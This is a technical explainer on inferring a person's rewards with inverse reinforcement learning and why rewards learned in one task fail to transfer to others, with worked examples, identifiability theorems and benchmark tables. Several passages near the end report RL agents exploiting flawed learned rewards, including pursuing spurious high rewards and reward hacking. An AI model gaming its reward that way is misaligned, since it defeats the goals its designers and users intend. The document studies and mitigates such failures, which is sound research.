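# Learning a person's preferences across tasks: why inferring one reward per task does not transfer, and the alternatives

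## Inferring what a person wants, one task at a time

Reward inference means working out what people want from what they do or choose. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. Economists study almost the same problem and call it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at very similar mathematics.

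*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how engineers used IRL to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used those preferences to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Each of these systems does only one job, but a household robot does many for the same person, and the standard methods give it no way to apply what it learned in one job to the next.

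### States, actions, rewards and policies

A home robot might lead a woman with a stiff shoulder through stretches that a physiotherapist prescribed, help her cook, and do some of the other housework. Each of these is a task, meaning a job in a given environment, with its own goal.

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. A state is everything relevant about one moment, which in the kitchen includes where the person is standing, what is on the hob and which shelf the plates are on. An action is something she can do next, such as reaching for a plate or asking the robot to fetch it. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after she acts. For example, if she reaches for a plate on the top shelf, she usually gets it but occasionally drops it. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

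The reward function then gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state. Because rewards arrive over time, the model also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy is a rule saying which action she takes in each state, possibly with probabilities, and the value of a policy is the discounted total that she can expect from following it:

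V(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states she passes through, r is the reward function and E means the average over everything that might happen. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for the policy with the highest value. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour.

Inferring her reward function is more useful than copying her policy when the environment changes. Suppose the robot moves the plates from the top shelf to the counter. A copied rule such as "when dinner is ready, reach up" is now useless, but a reward function that penalizes high reaches still leads to a sensible plan. Arora and Doshi give this as one of the main attractions of IRL, since even a small change in the environment can spoil a learned policy while leaving the reward function intact. The hope that rewards transfer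 is therefore as old as the field. But in this example the environment changes while the task stays the same, and transferring a reward to a different task is harder.

### Rewards as weighted features

A kitchen has far too many states for anyone to assign a reward to each one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) made the problem manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Their example was motorway driving, where a driver trades off features such as following distance, speed and staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the weights, which is the practical reason for inferring them.

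For the woman in the kitchen, let the features be minutes spent and high reaches made. Say that each minute has a weight of −0.1 and each high reach a weight of −1, so that she would spend up to ten extra minutes to avoid one reach. If she fetches everything herself, dinner takes 20 minutes and two high reaches. If she waits for the robot to fetch things, it takes 30 minutes and no high reaches. Leaving discounting aside, the totals are:

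- fetching things herself: 20 × (−0.1) + 2 × (−1) = −4
- waiting for the robot: 30 × (−0.1) + 0 × (−1) = −3

The reward is r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state s and w lists their weights. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the discounted feature totals that the policy produces on average. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. A robot can estimate them from recordings without knowing the weights.

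However, the robot cannot learn a preference that its features leave out. If lifting a heavy pan also hurts her and no feature records it, no choice of weights can express that. Abbeel and Ng proved that the resulting loss in performance stays in proportion to the size of what the features miss, so the loss is small when the list of features is nearly complete. Even a robot that has the two weights right for cooking still has to find out whether they hold during the stretches, where the goal is to raise the arm.

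### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by the person whose reward the robot is trying to infer. To get from the recording to a reward, the robot needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The first IRL papers assumed that people always take the best available action. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's look back at a 2019 paper about assisting people who are still learning what they want, this assumption proved untenable, both because people are not fully rational and because the set of reward functions under consideration almost certainly leaves out the true one. The standard replacement is that people take better actions more often:

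P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Z

Q(s, a) is the discounted total she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Z makes the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1, and α sets how reliably she picks the best one. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and when α is large she nearly always chooses the best action. With α = 1 and the totals above, she is about 2.7 times as likely to wait for the robot as to fetch things herself.

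Economists use the same formula but often explain it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the person always chooses the best action, but the choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person knows. The two explanations can lead a robot to different conclusions. If the woman reaches for the top shelf one morning, she may have made a mistake, or she may have taken a painkiller that the robot did not detect. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, found the formula awkward and hard to justify, and offered an alternative that starts from a belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is.

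Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the person's feature totals score higher than those of every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the margin is close to zero, some mixture of the collected policies does about as well as the person, judged by the person's own reward. The guarantee covers only performance, and the weights may be wrong. Wrong weights that produce the right behaviour do no harm in the kitchen where the robot learned them, but they can produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

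### Learning from comparisons

The woman can also make a preference comparison, in which she watches two recordings of the robot setting the table, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. Woodworth (2020), in *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, points out that a goal is often much easier to recognise than to demonstrate, for instance when the robot's body is unlike the person's. A woman who cannot lift her arm above her head can still judge how well a robot clears a high cupboard, even though she cannot show it how.

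The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. In the form that Zhou and Biyik (2026) use in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the probability that a person prefers recording B to recording A is

P(B over A) = exp(β R(B)) / ( exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)) )

where R is the total reward of a recording and β plays the part that α played above. Put in the two ways of making dinner, with R(A) = −4 for fetching things herself, R(B) = −3 for waiting, and β = 1. Then exp(−3) is about 0.050 and exp(−4) about 0.018, so the probability that she prefers waiting is 0.050 / 0.068, or about 0.73. With β = 3 it would be about 0.95. Adding 10 to both totals would change neither figure, because only the difference between the totals matters.

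A reward model is a trained network that predicts reward, usually fitted to comparisons of this kind. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability the formula gives to the answers people gave. The method needs a lot of data because each answer carries at most one bit of information, and Zhou and Biyik observe that asking one person thousands of questions is often impractical. Even so, training a reward model on human preferences and then optimising an AI system against it had become the default by 2022, according to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*.

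### The argument of 2018

These formulas infer a task's reward from that task's data alone. Such single-task inference uses nothing learned about a woman while she stretches to infer what she wants while she cooks. Woodworth, Ferrari and two other computer scientists at the University of California San Diego criticized this limitation in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (2018). They wanted robots that could support rehabilitation and home care, and imagined one that watches someone stretch a shoulder and later helps the same person cook. Having seen what the shoulder cannot do, the robot should suggest keeping the utensils somewhere easier to reach. In his later thesis, Woodworth called what someone wants within one task a local preference, and what they bring to every task a global one.

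Their argument runs in five steps, and the steps are of different kinds:

1. Traditional IRL models a task's reward as "a single atomic entity", independent of the rewards for other tasks. This is an empirical claim about the methods in use in 2018.
2. People behave differently in different tasks. This is empirical too, and hardly anyone would dispute it.
3. A learner facing a new task must therefore either discard what it knows and start from scratch, or find one reward function that explains all behaviour in all tasks. This is a logical step, and it holds if the learner can treat rewards only as unrelated or as identical.
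4. Both courses are costly. Starting from scratch is inefficient and never builds up a general model of the person, while a single reward for everything is extremely complex and takes huge numbers of demonstrations over a wide variety of tasks. These are empirical claims, except that a learner which discards everything has no general model by definition.
5. A robot therefore needs a method that transfers knowledge from past tasks to new ones. This follows only if the person's rewards in different tasks have something in common, which is an empirical matter.

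The argument is good, but two of its steps need qualifying. First, the choice between starting again for each task and fitting one reward to all of them is forced because the argument assumes no link between tasks. Treating each reward as one piece is not enough to force it. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids the choice by giving each task its own complete set of weights and penalizing weights that are far from the average across tasks. Each reward stays whole, and the tasks still inform one another. Second, the conclusion requires the rewards to be related. If they are unrelated, the same paper points out, nothing can beat running a single-task method on each task separately. The case for transfer therefore depends on the fact that people bring some of the same wants to different tasks.

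One reward function can also explain different behaviour in different tasks. The woman may reach up in her sister's kitchen and never in her own simply because the plates are in different places. A pooled reward, meaning one reward function fitted to the data from all tasks together, has difficulty when the same feature has to count in opposite directions. She raises her arm ten times in a stretching session because the physiotherapist told her to, but avoids raising it when she cooks. If the only features are minutes and high reaches, no single pair of weights explains both behaviours. Adding the feature "high reach that belongs to a prescribed stretch" would fix this case, but each new task may need another added feature. This is presumably the complexity that Woodworth and colleagues had in mind.

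Woodworth and colleagues assert these drawbacks but do not measure how large they are, since their experiments include neither course as a baseline. Some methods of the time were also less rigid than the traditional kind, and they cite earlier work that links the rewards of several tasks. Their remedy splits each reward into a part that stays the same for a person across tasks and a part specific to each task. They tried it with four volunteers who chose exercises with a robot's help.

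### Three situations called "multi-task"

Anyone looking for evidence on this argument meets a problem of vocabulary, because researchers use "multi-task" for at least three different situations.

In the stiff shoulder example, one person does several tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which the 2018 paper builds on, studies the same situation. It defines a task as an environment together with a task reward, and gives the example of someone who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues, and who has the same concern for health, money and morals in each task.

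In other papers, several people do the same task. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses "task" to mean one agent's reward function, so a hundred commuters on one train network count as a hundred tasks. The commuters share the network but differ in how they weigh speed, cost and crowding. In the household, this would be a hundred patients in identical kitchens, and the robot would learn how the patients differ.

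Still other work studies one reward pursued in several environments. For example, the woman cooks the same dinner, with the same wants, in her own kitchen, her sister's and a holiday flat. The pooled formula, one of the two existing options that Woodworth and colleagues describe, fits this case exactly because it assumes that a single reward function underlies the behaviour in every environment.

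Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat one expert on different tasks and different experts on one task as mathematically equivalent, since both can be written as a set of related reward functions. But the reasons for believing that the rewards are related differ between the two cases. Tran and colleagues assume that a small number of shared patterns underlies everyone's choices, which they find plausible partly because all the agents face the same dynamics. They can also fill gaps in one commuter's record from the records of others who passed through the same stations. A woman who stretches on a mat and then cooks gives the robot no such overlap, because no recording of her stretching includes a hob. Good results with many commuters are therefore weak evidence that the approach would work for one person doing many chores.

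Amin and colleagues assume that the robot knows the task reward in full, so only the person's own reward is unknown. Most of their results hold equally when the task reward is zero everywhere. Under this assumption, one person doing several tasks is in effect one unknown reward in several environments. This no longer holds if the robot does not know how much the person cares about the task. For example, a woman who leaves the top shelf alone may have a bad shoulder, or she may not care much about dinner.

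## Why a reward inferred from one task does not settle the next

Suppose the robot has watched the woman stretch for months and now has to help her cook for the first time. Its months of watching can fail to help in two ways. The robot may have no reason to think that her reward for cooking is related to her reward for stretching. It may also have inferred the wrong reward for stretching, because many reward functions produce exactly the behaviour it watched. Watching her stretch in more varied surroundings can help it correct the stretching reward, but won't show it how that reward relates to the one for cooking.

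### Unlinked rewards

Write r₁ for her reward in the stretching task, r₂ for her reward in the cooking task, and D₁ for everything the robot recorded while she stretched. Before it records anything, the robot has a prior, which gives a probability to each possible pair of rewards. To treat the two rewards as unrelated objects is to choose a prior in which they are independent, so that p(r₁, r₂) = p(r₁) p(r₂). The recordings depend only on the stretching reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, meaning the probabilities after the robot has seen the data:

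p(r₂ | D₁) = p(r₂) × [ Σ p(r₁) p(D₁ | r₁) ] / p(D₁)

p(r₂ | D₁) = p(r₂) × p(D₁) / p(D₁) = p(r₂)

The sum runs over all possible stretching rewards and equals p(D₁), so the data cancel. After months of stretching, the robot's beliefs about cooking are exactly what they were at the start. More recordings or a better algorithm would not change this. Even if the woman wrote down her exact stretching reward, the robot would learn nothing about cooking, because independence also means that p(r₂ | r₁) = p(r₂).

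Her reliability in picking the best action, α, may still be the same in both tasks. If so, a better estimate of α from the stretching helps the robot interpret her cooking more accurately once she starts to cook, but until then it has only its prior over her cooking preferences.

Tasks are linked when the prior makes their rewards depend on each other. Suppose a person's reward weight on high reaches is either −1 or 0, with even odds, in each of two chores, cooking and hanging up laundry. If the weights are independent, a robot that learns that the weight is −1 in cooking still gives −1 a probability of 50 per cent in laundry. If the robot believes that the two weights agree nine times in ten, the same discovery raises the probability to 90 per cent. The robot can't get that belief from watching the person cook, so it needs another source, such as knowing that high reaches strain the same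 shoulders in both chores, or records of other people doing both.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A designer can link the tasks by choosing a different prior. Ambiguity about the reward is harder to remove, because it arises within a single task and remains even if the robot has unlimited recordings.

The simplest case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it is always a possible answer, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another case, a reward that is positive for the action the person takes in each state and zero for all other actions. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it only copies the policy and doesn't explain why the person acts that way.

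The assumption that people take better actions more often, with probabilities that follow the exponential formula, gets rid of some of these answers. Under that formula a reward of zero everywhere predicts purely random choices, so it no longer fits a person who shows any preference. But a large family of rewards still fits. One way to move around in this family is potential shaping, which starts from any function Φ that gives a number to each state and changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ as follows:

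r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Say that Φ is 5 beside the hob and 0 elsewhere. The woman now gets a bonus for walking up to the hob and pays it back when she leaves. Over a whole sequence of states the additions cancel in pairs:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − … = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on where she started, so it doesn't change how the plans rank. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, the only other changes guaranteed to preserve the best policies are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant.

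Cao and colleagues described the whole family for a person who follows the exponential formula. In their version the person also gets a small bonus for keeping her choices varied, which is one way to derive the formula. Take α = 1, let π be the policy that the robot observed, and let v be any function at all that gives a number to each state. Then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

is a reward function that produces exactly the policy π. Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the states that may follow. Under this reward, v(s) turns out to be the value of state s, meaning the discounted total that she can expect from there on. The robot can read π off the recordings, but nothing in them reveals v.

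Counting also shows that the recordings can't determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the k actions in each state add up to 1, so the recordings supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. Cao and colleagues explain that the ambiguity arises because behaviour reflects immediate reward and future prospects added together. For example, someone who keeps leaving a room may enjoy the walk or may want to be somewhere else.

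A house with two rooms is enough to show this. State A is the kitchen and state B is the hall, and in each the woman can stay or move to the other room. Let γ be 0.5, and suppose that in the recordings she stays half the time and moves half the time in each room. Since log 0.5 is −0.693, the formula gives the following rewards for two choices of v.

| Choice of v | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
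|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 | 0.307 | 1.307 | −0.693 | −1.693 |

For example, the reward for moving from A in the lower row is −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.307. With the upper row she is indifferent to everything, so she chooses at random. She also chooses at random with the lower row, because the difference in immediate reward is cancelled by the difference in what the next room is worth. In the kitchen, moving gives 1 more reward than staying, but staying keeps her in a room worth 2 instead of 0, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 one step later. In the hall, moving gives 1 less reward than staying but takes her to the better room, which makes up the difference.

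Suppose the door is now locked from the kitchen side, so that "move" leaves her in the kitchen. Both actions then have the same consequences, so only their immediate rewards matter. The reward in the upper row still predicts that she will try to move 50 per cent of the time, while the reward in the lower row predicts exp(1.307) / (exp(0.307) + exp(1.307)), or 73 per cent. These predictions differ even though no recording made with the door open could have distinguished the two rewards.

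This is consistent with the theorem that shaping is harmless, because the error comes from storing the bonus with the action when the bonus depends on where the action leads. The value 1.307 was right for a move that ends in the hall. If the robot recalculated the bonus for a move that ends in the kitchen, it would get −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.307, the same as for staying, and it would predict 50 per cent again. But it cannot tell how much of the 1.307 is bonus and how much is a real liking for getting up and walking. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue more generally in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward that depends on state and action can stop producing the right policy once the dynamics change.

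Setting v = 0 is not a safe default either, because it means assuming that the woman never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

### Watching a second environment

The locked door that exposed the ambiguity can also resolve it. Suppose the robot watches her in the locked kitchen and finds that she tries to move a fraction p of the time. Since nothing but immediate reward matters there,

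log( p / (1 − p) ) = r(A, move) − r(A, stay)

The recordings from the open house give the same difference in terms of v. The log π terms cancel because she chose evenly, which leaves

r(A, move) − r(A, stay) = 0.5 × ( v(A) − v(B) )

Combining the two gives v(A) − v(B) = 2 log( p / (1 − p) ). If she tries the door half the time, the difference is 0. If she tries it 73 per cent of the time, the difference is 2. Only a constant remains unknown, because adding c to both values of v adds 0.5c to every reward, which changes no choice.

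Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if a person has the same reward function in two environments whose dynamics or discount factors differ enough, her policies in the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. They also found that one environment can be enough if she faces a deadline. Her last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and the reward she gets at the end, so her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, and the robot can compare her choices at different times. This works if the robot knows the reward at the end, the reward function does not change with time, and she can move among the states freely enough. For example, a robot may learn more about a woman's preferences if she always eats at seven than if she eats whenever she is ready.

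*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Each action has a matrix I − γT, where T is the table of transition probabilities for that action and I is the identity matrix. For each environment, the matrices for all actions are stacked on top of one another, and the two stacks are then placed side by side. The environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the combined matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The two-room house has two states, so the rank must be 3. Combining the open house with the locked one gives a rank of 3, while combining two copies of the open house gives only 2.

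Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. But real environments usually contain something that the person cannot influence, such as the weather, and they proved that no number of such environments is enough to determine the reward. If the woman enjoys sunshine, this adds the same amount to every plan she could make, so it never affects her choices.

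The robot may not need to know the person's exact reward. Rolland and colleagues asked when every reward that fits the observed environments also gives the right policy in a particular new environment. They found that this happens exactly when watching the person in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid where wind pushes the walker about, the reward remained ambiguous however many experts they observed. But after they had observed four experts, each in a different distribution of winds, observing more did not narrow it down further, and a policy computed from the recovered reward was optimal under winds that no expert had faced.

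A reward is also easier to recover if it is assumed to depend on a short list of features. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, which has 400 states, the rank was 552, below the necessary 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two environments were enough to recover it exactly. In the kitchen, the weights on minutes and high reaches should likewise be easier to recover than a separate reward for every state, if those are the right features.

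All of these theorems assume that the robot knows the person's policy exactly, but it has only a limited number of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this matters with an example of two states and two actions. The person wants to be in state 1. Her actions have no effect on where she goes next in one environment, and almost none in the other. The two environments pass the rank test together, however small the effect is. Yet she behaves almost at random in both, so the opposite of her reward fits nearly as well as the true one. In a new environment where her actions decide where she goes, a policy computed from the opposite reward would steer her away from state 1.

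They replaced the pass-or-fail test with an angle. Each environment leaves a flat set of rewards that fit, like a line on a map, and the true reward lies where the two sets cross. When they cross at a wide angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing point only slightly. When they are almost parallel, the same error moves it a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the loss in any new environment is at most

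ε = ε̂ / ( C × sin²(θ/2) )

where ε̂ measures how far the observed behaviour is from optimal under the recovered reward, θ is the angle and C depends on the environment and on the model of choice. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. They also proved a more modest result for a robot that has watched only one environment, namely that its reward transfers approximately to dynamics that are close to the observed ones. Moving the plates down one shelf may be close enough, whereas moving to a new house probably is not.

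These guarantees are weak in practice. With the usual exponential formula, the bound grows exponentially as the person looks further ahead, so it is useful only if the recovered reward fits extremely well. In a test on another windy grid, transfer improved as the two winds grew stronger and the angle widened. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than a household robot could realistically collect.

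### Choosing which environments to watch

If demonstrations are hard to get, it makes sense to collect them where the learner will learn most from them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner has a fixed list of environments with different dynamics, and in each round it picks one and watches the expert act there. This suits cases where rearranging the environment is easier than getting another demonstration. For example, a robot could put the plates on a different shelf every evening, but it can watch the woman cook only one dinner an evening.

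The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights in every environment. For each environment it computes how strongly the best policy would respond to a small change in the weights. If a change would alter the policy a great deal, a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. If it would not alter the policy at all, as with potential shaping, no amount of watching there can help. The algorithm then has two phases:

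1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the available environments in turn and fits the weights to what it has seen.
2. After that, it picks whichever environment would add most to what it already knows, watches the expert there, fits the weights again and repeats.

Villin and colleagues proved that the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Once the warm-up is over, this rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list. An environment outside the list adds a further loss, which comes from whatever cannot be learned from any of the listed environments. More demonstrations do not reduce this further loss. For example, if the woman has never faced a locked door or anything like it, watching her more often with the doors open will not show what she would do at one.

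The gain was clearest in a set of 100 random mazes, where a learner that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When every goal is out of reach, the expert wanders at random, and the learner can infer that all the squares she can reach are equally good. A robot might likewise learn something from what the woman does on a day when she cannot finish dinner.

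Villin and colleagues also collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten random environments and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. In the uneven sets, rewards transferred well between some of the ten environments and badly between others. The figures below show the worst loss, multiplied by 100; lower is better.

| Method | Ten evenly different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
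|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the bottom two rows, a reward inferred in one environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's policy. The usual argument for IRL, that rewards transfer better than policies, held here only when the learner had seen several environments. Actively choosing environments helped most when those on the list varied in how informative they were, and hardly at all when they were equally informative. It also did slightly better without the warm-up that the proof relies on, so the theory does not yet fully explain why the method works. The environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the simulated experts followed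 the assumed formula exactly.

### Making do with one environment

When the robot has only one environment to learn from, it can try to settle the reward with an assumption. Fu and colleagues assumed that the reward depends on the state alone. In the two-room house, this means that staying in the kitchen and moving from it must give the same reward. The difference 0.5 × (v(A) − v(B)) is then 0, so v is constant, and the robot correctly predicts even choices behind the locked door without having seen any. The prediction is correct only if she is indifferent to walking.

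Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two things against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrations. The other is a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the demonstrated steps from the imitated ones. The discriminator scores each step by

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, so the function h can absorb any shaping and leave g as the reward. After training, one keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends on state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are linked. Linked roughly means that one can get from any state to any other through a chain of pairs that share a possible predecessor. Cao and colleagues later pointed out that the linking condition is incomplete on some readings. If there is only one possible action, the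 states may all be linked, but watching someone who has no choices reveals nothing about the reward. They supplied a version that also requires enough variety in the actions.

Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl on the other two legs and scored 130. The policy that had imitated the healthy ant scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward therefore transferred much better than the learned behaviour, but it led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

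Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can lower performance even when nothing changes. On a standard running task, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not, perhaps because the true reward in that task depends partly on actions. Many of the woman's preferences also depend on actions, since reaching is what hurts her. A designer can get around this by including the height of her arm in the state, but has to think of it beforehand. The later method *f-IRL* (2020) relies on the same assumption.

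A robot can also accept that it does not know the reward and choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Suppose a robot has to decide for the woman in the locked kitchen, and knows only that moving is worth between 1 less and 1 more than staying. It could lose 1 per step if it always moves, but at most 0.5 if it moves half the time. The designer can also use the calculation to see how bad the outcome could be. If even the most cautious choice might be very bad, the robot should ask for more information before it acts. This approach gives up performance in the likely case because it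 ignores how probable each reward is.

### Training a new agent on the learned reward

A simple way to test whether a learned reward is usable is to freeze it, discard the agent that trained alongside it, and train a new agent on it from scratch. This is much easier than transfer to a new task, since neither the goal nor the environment changes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that learned rewards often fail even this test.

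McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from preference comparisons, using a simulated judge that answered according to a known true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better but made new agents trained on the learned reward worse. They think this is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good behaviour for the judge to compare. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. They did not find this effect in small environments with few states, so it may not be general.

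One of those small environments had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely went to the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave places there a high reward by accident. Some new agents pursued these false rewards and scored close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward models, the false rewards mostly cancelled out, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agent, so testing only that agent would have revealed neither the false rewards nor the benefit of averaging.

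McKinney and colleagues seem right to conclude that a method whose reward cannot train a new agent has learned a policy, and that the reward only helped it learn that policy.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), showed what can go wrong when the environment does change. In a simple grid, a network learned a reward that closely matched the true one throughout training. An analysis of which parts of the image affected the network's output showed that it had learned a different rule. In a modified grid, that rule would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal, and the agent would have earned nothing.

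More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward function. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction. The paper recommends training the new agent for the same number of steps as those agents, so a reward may be reliable only for agents much like the ones that helped to produce it.

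### The goal of a new task

All the theorems on varied environments assume that the person's reward function stays the same, though the dynamics and her patience may change. This assumption fits a woman who does her stretches at home, at the clinic and in a hotel room. If the environments vary enough and she chooses roughly as the formula assumes, the robot can learn her stretching reward up to a constant.

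Then she goes into the kitchen to make dinner. The robot now knows exactly how much a raised arm was worth during the exercises, and if it applies that reward unchanged, it will encourage her to reach for the top shelf. It cannot tell from the exercises that she would like the onions soft, or even that she wants to eat. If the prior treats the two rewards as independent, the two-line derivation applies, and ten more hotel rooms would not change the robot's beliefs about dinner. Amin and colleagues proved that in repeated IRL, a learner who chooses the tasks can identify the preferences a person brings to all of them, but someone still has to tell the learner the goal of each task. In the kitchen, the woman has to say what she wants for dinner, show the robot how she makes it, or choose from a few meals it proposes.

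## Starting again for each task, or fitting one reward to all of them

A robot that assumes no link between tasks can learn the woman's cooking reward from scratch, or it can fit a single reward to everything she does. Woodworth and colleagues rejected both options in 2018 because of their drawbacks. Other researchers have measured those drawbacks, and large reward models have since made fitting a single reward look much better than it did then.

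Let K be the number of tasks and Dᵢ the data from task i. Write ℓᵢ(r) = log p(Dᵢ | r) for how well a reward r explains those data. Starting again means solving K separate problems:

r̂ᵢ = argmax ℓᵢ(r), for each task i

Here argmax picks out the reward that makes the expression largest. Pooling means solving a single problem:

r̂ = argmax [ ℓ₁(r) + ℓ₂(r) + … + ℓ_K(r) ]

Fitting one reward to all K tasks is the same problem as fitting a separate reward to each, with the added constraint that the K rewards are equal. A single reward therefore never fits the recorded data better than separate rewards do. It can still predict new behaviour better, because it is learned from the data for every task.

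A simple case shows when it does. Suppose the robot wants to know only the woman's weight on high reaches in each task, and has n noisy measurements per task, each with error variance σ². Separate estimates have an average squared error of σ²/n. A pooled estimate has an average squared error of σ²/(Kn) + s², where s² is the variance of her true weights across the tasks. Pooling does better when

s² < (σ²/n) × (1 − 1/K)

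With two tasks and σ² = 1, s² is 0.01 if her weight is −1 in cooking and −0.8 in hanging up laundry. Pooling then does better until the robot has 50 measurements from each task. If the second task is instead the prescribed stretches, where her weight is +1, s² is 1 and pooling does worse even with one measurement from each.

### What one task costs

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors taught an AI agent a range of benchmark tasks by choosing between pairs of short clips. Each task took several hundred to several thousand choices at three to five seconds each, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours in total. That is tolerable for one task, but at the same rate, teaching an agent 20 household chores would take somebody between 10 and 100 hours.

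Feedback is more expensive to collect when the material takes longer to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then another 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Making three comparisons per passage reduced the average time, including reading time, to about 2.3 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 minutes for a written summary. But a written summary may contain thousands of bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a comparison.

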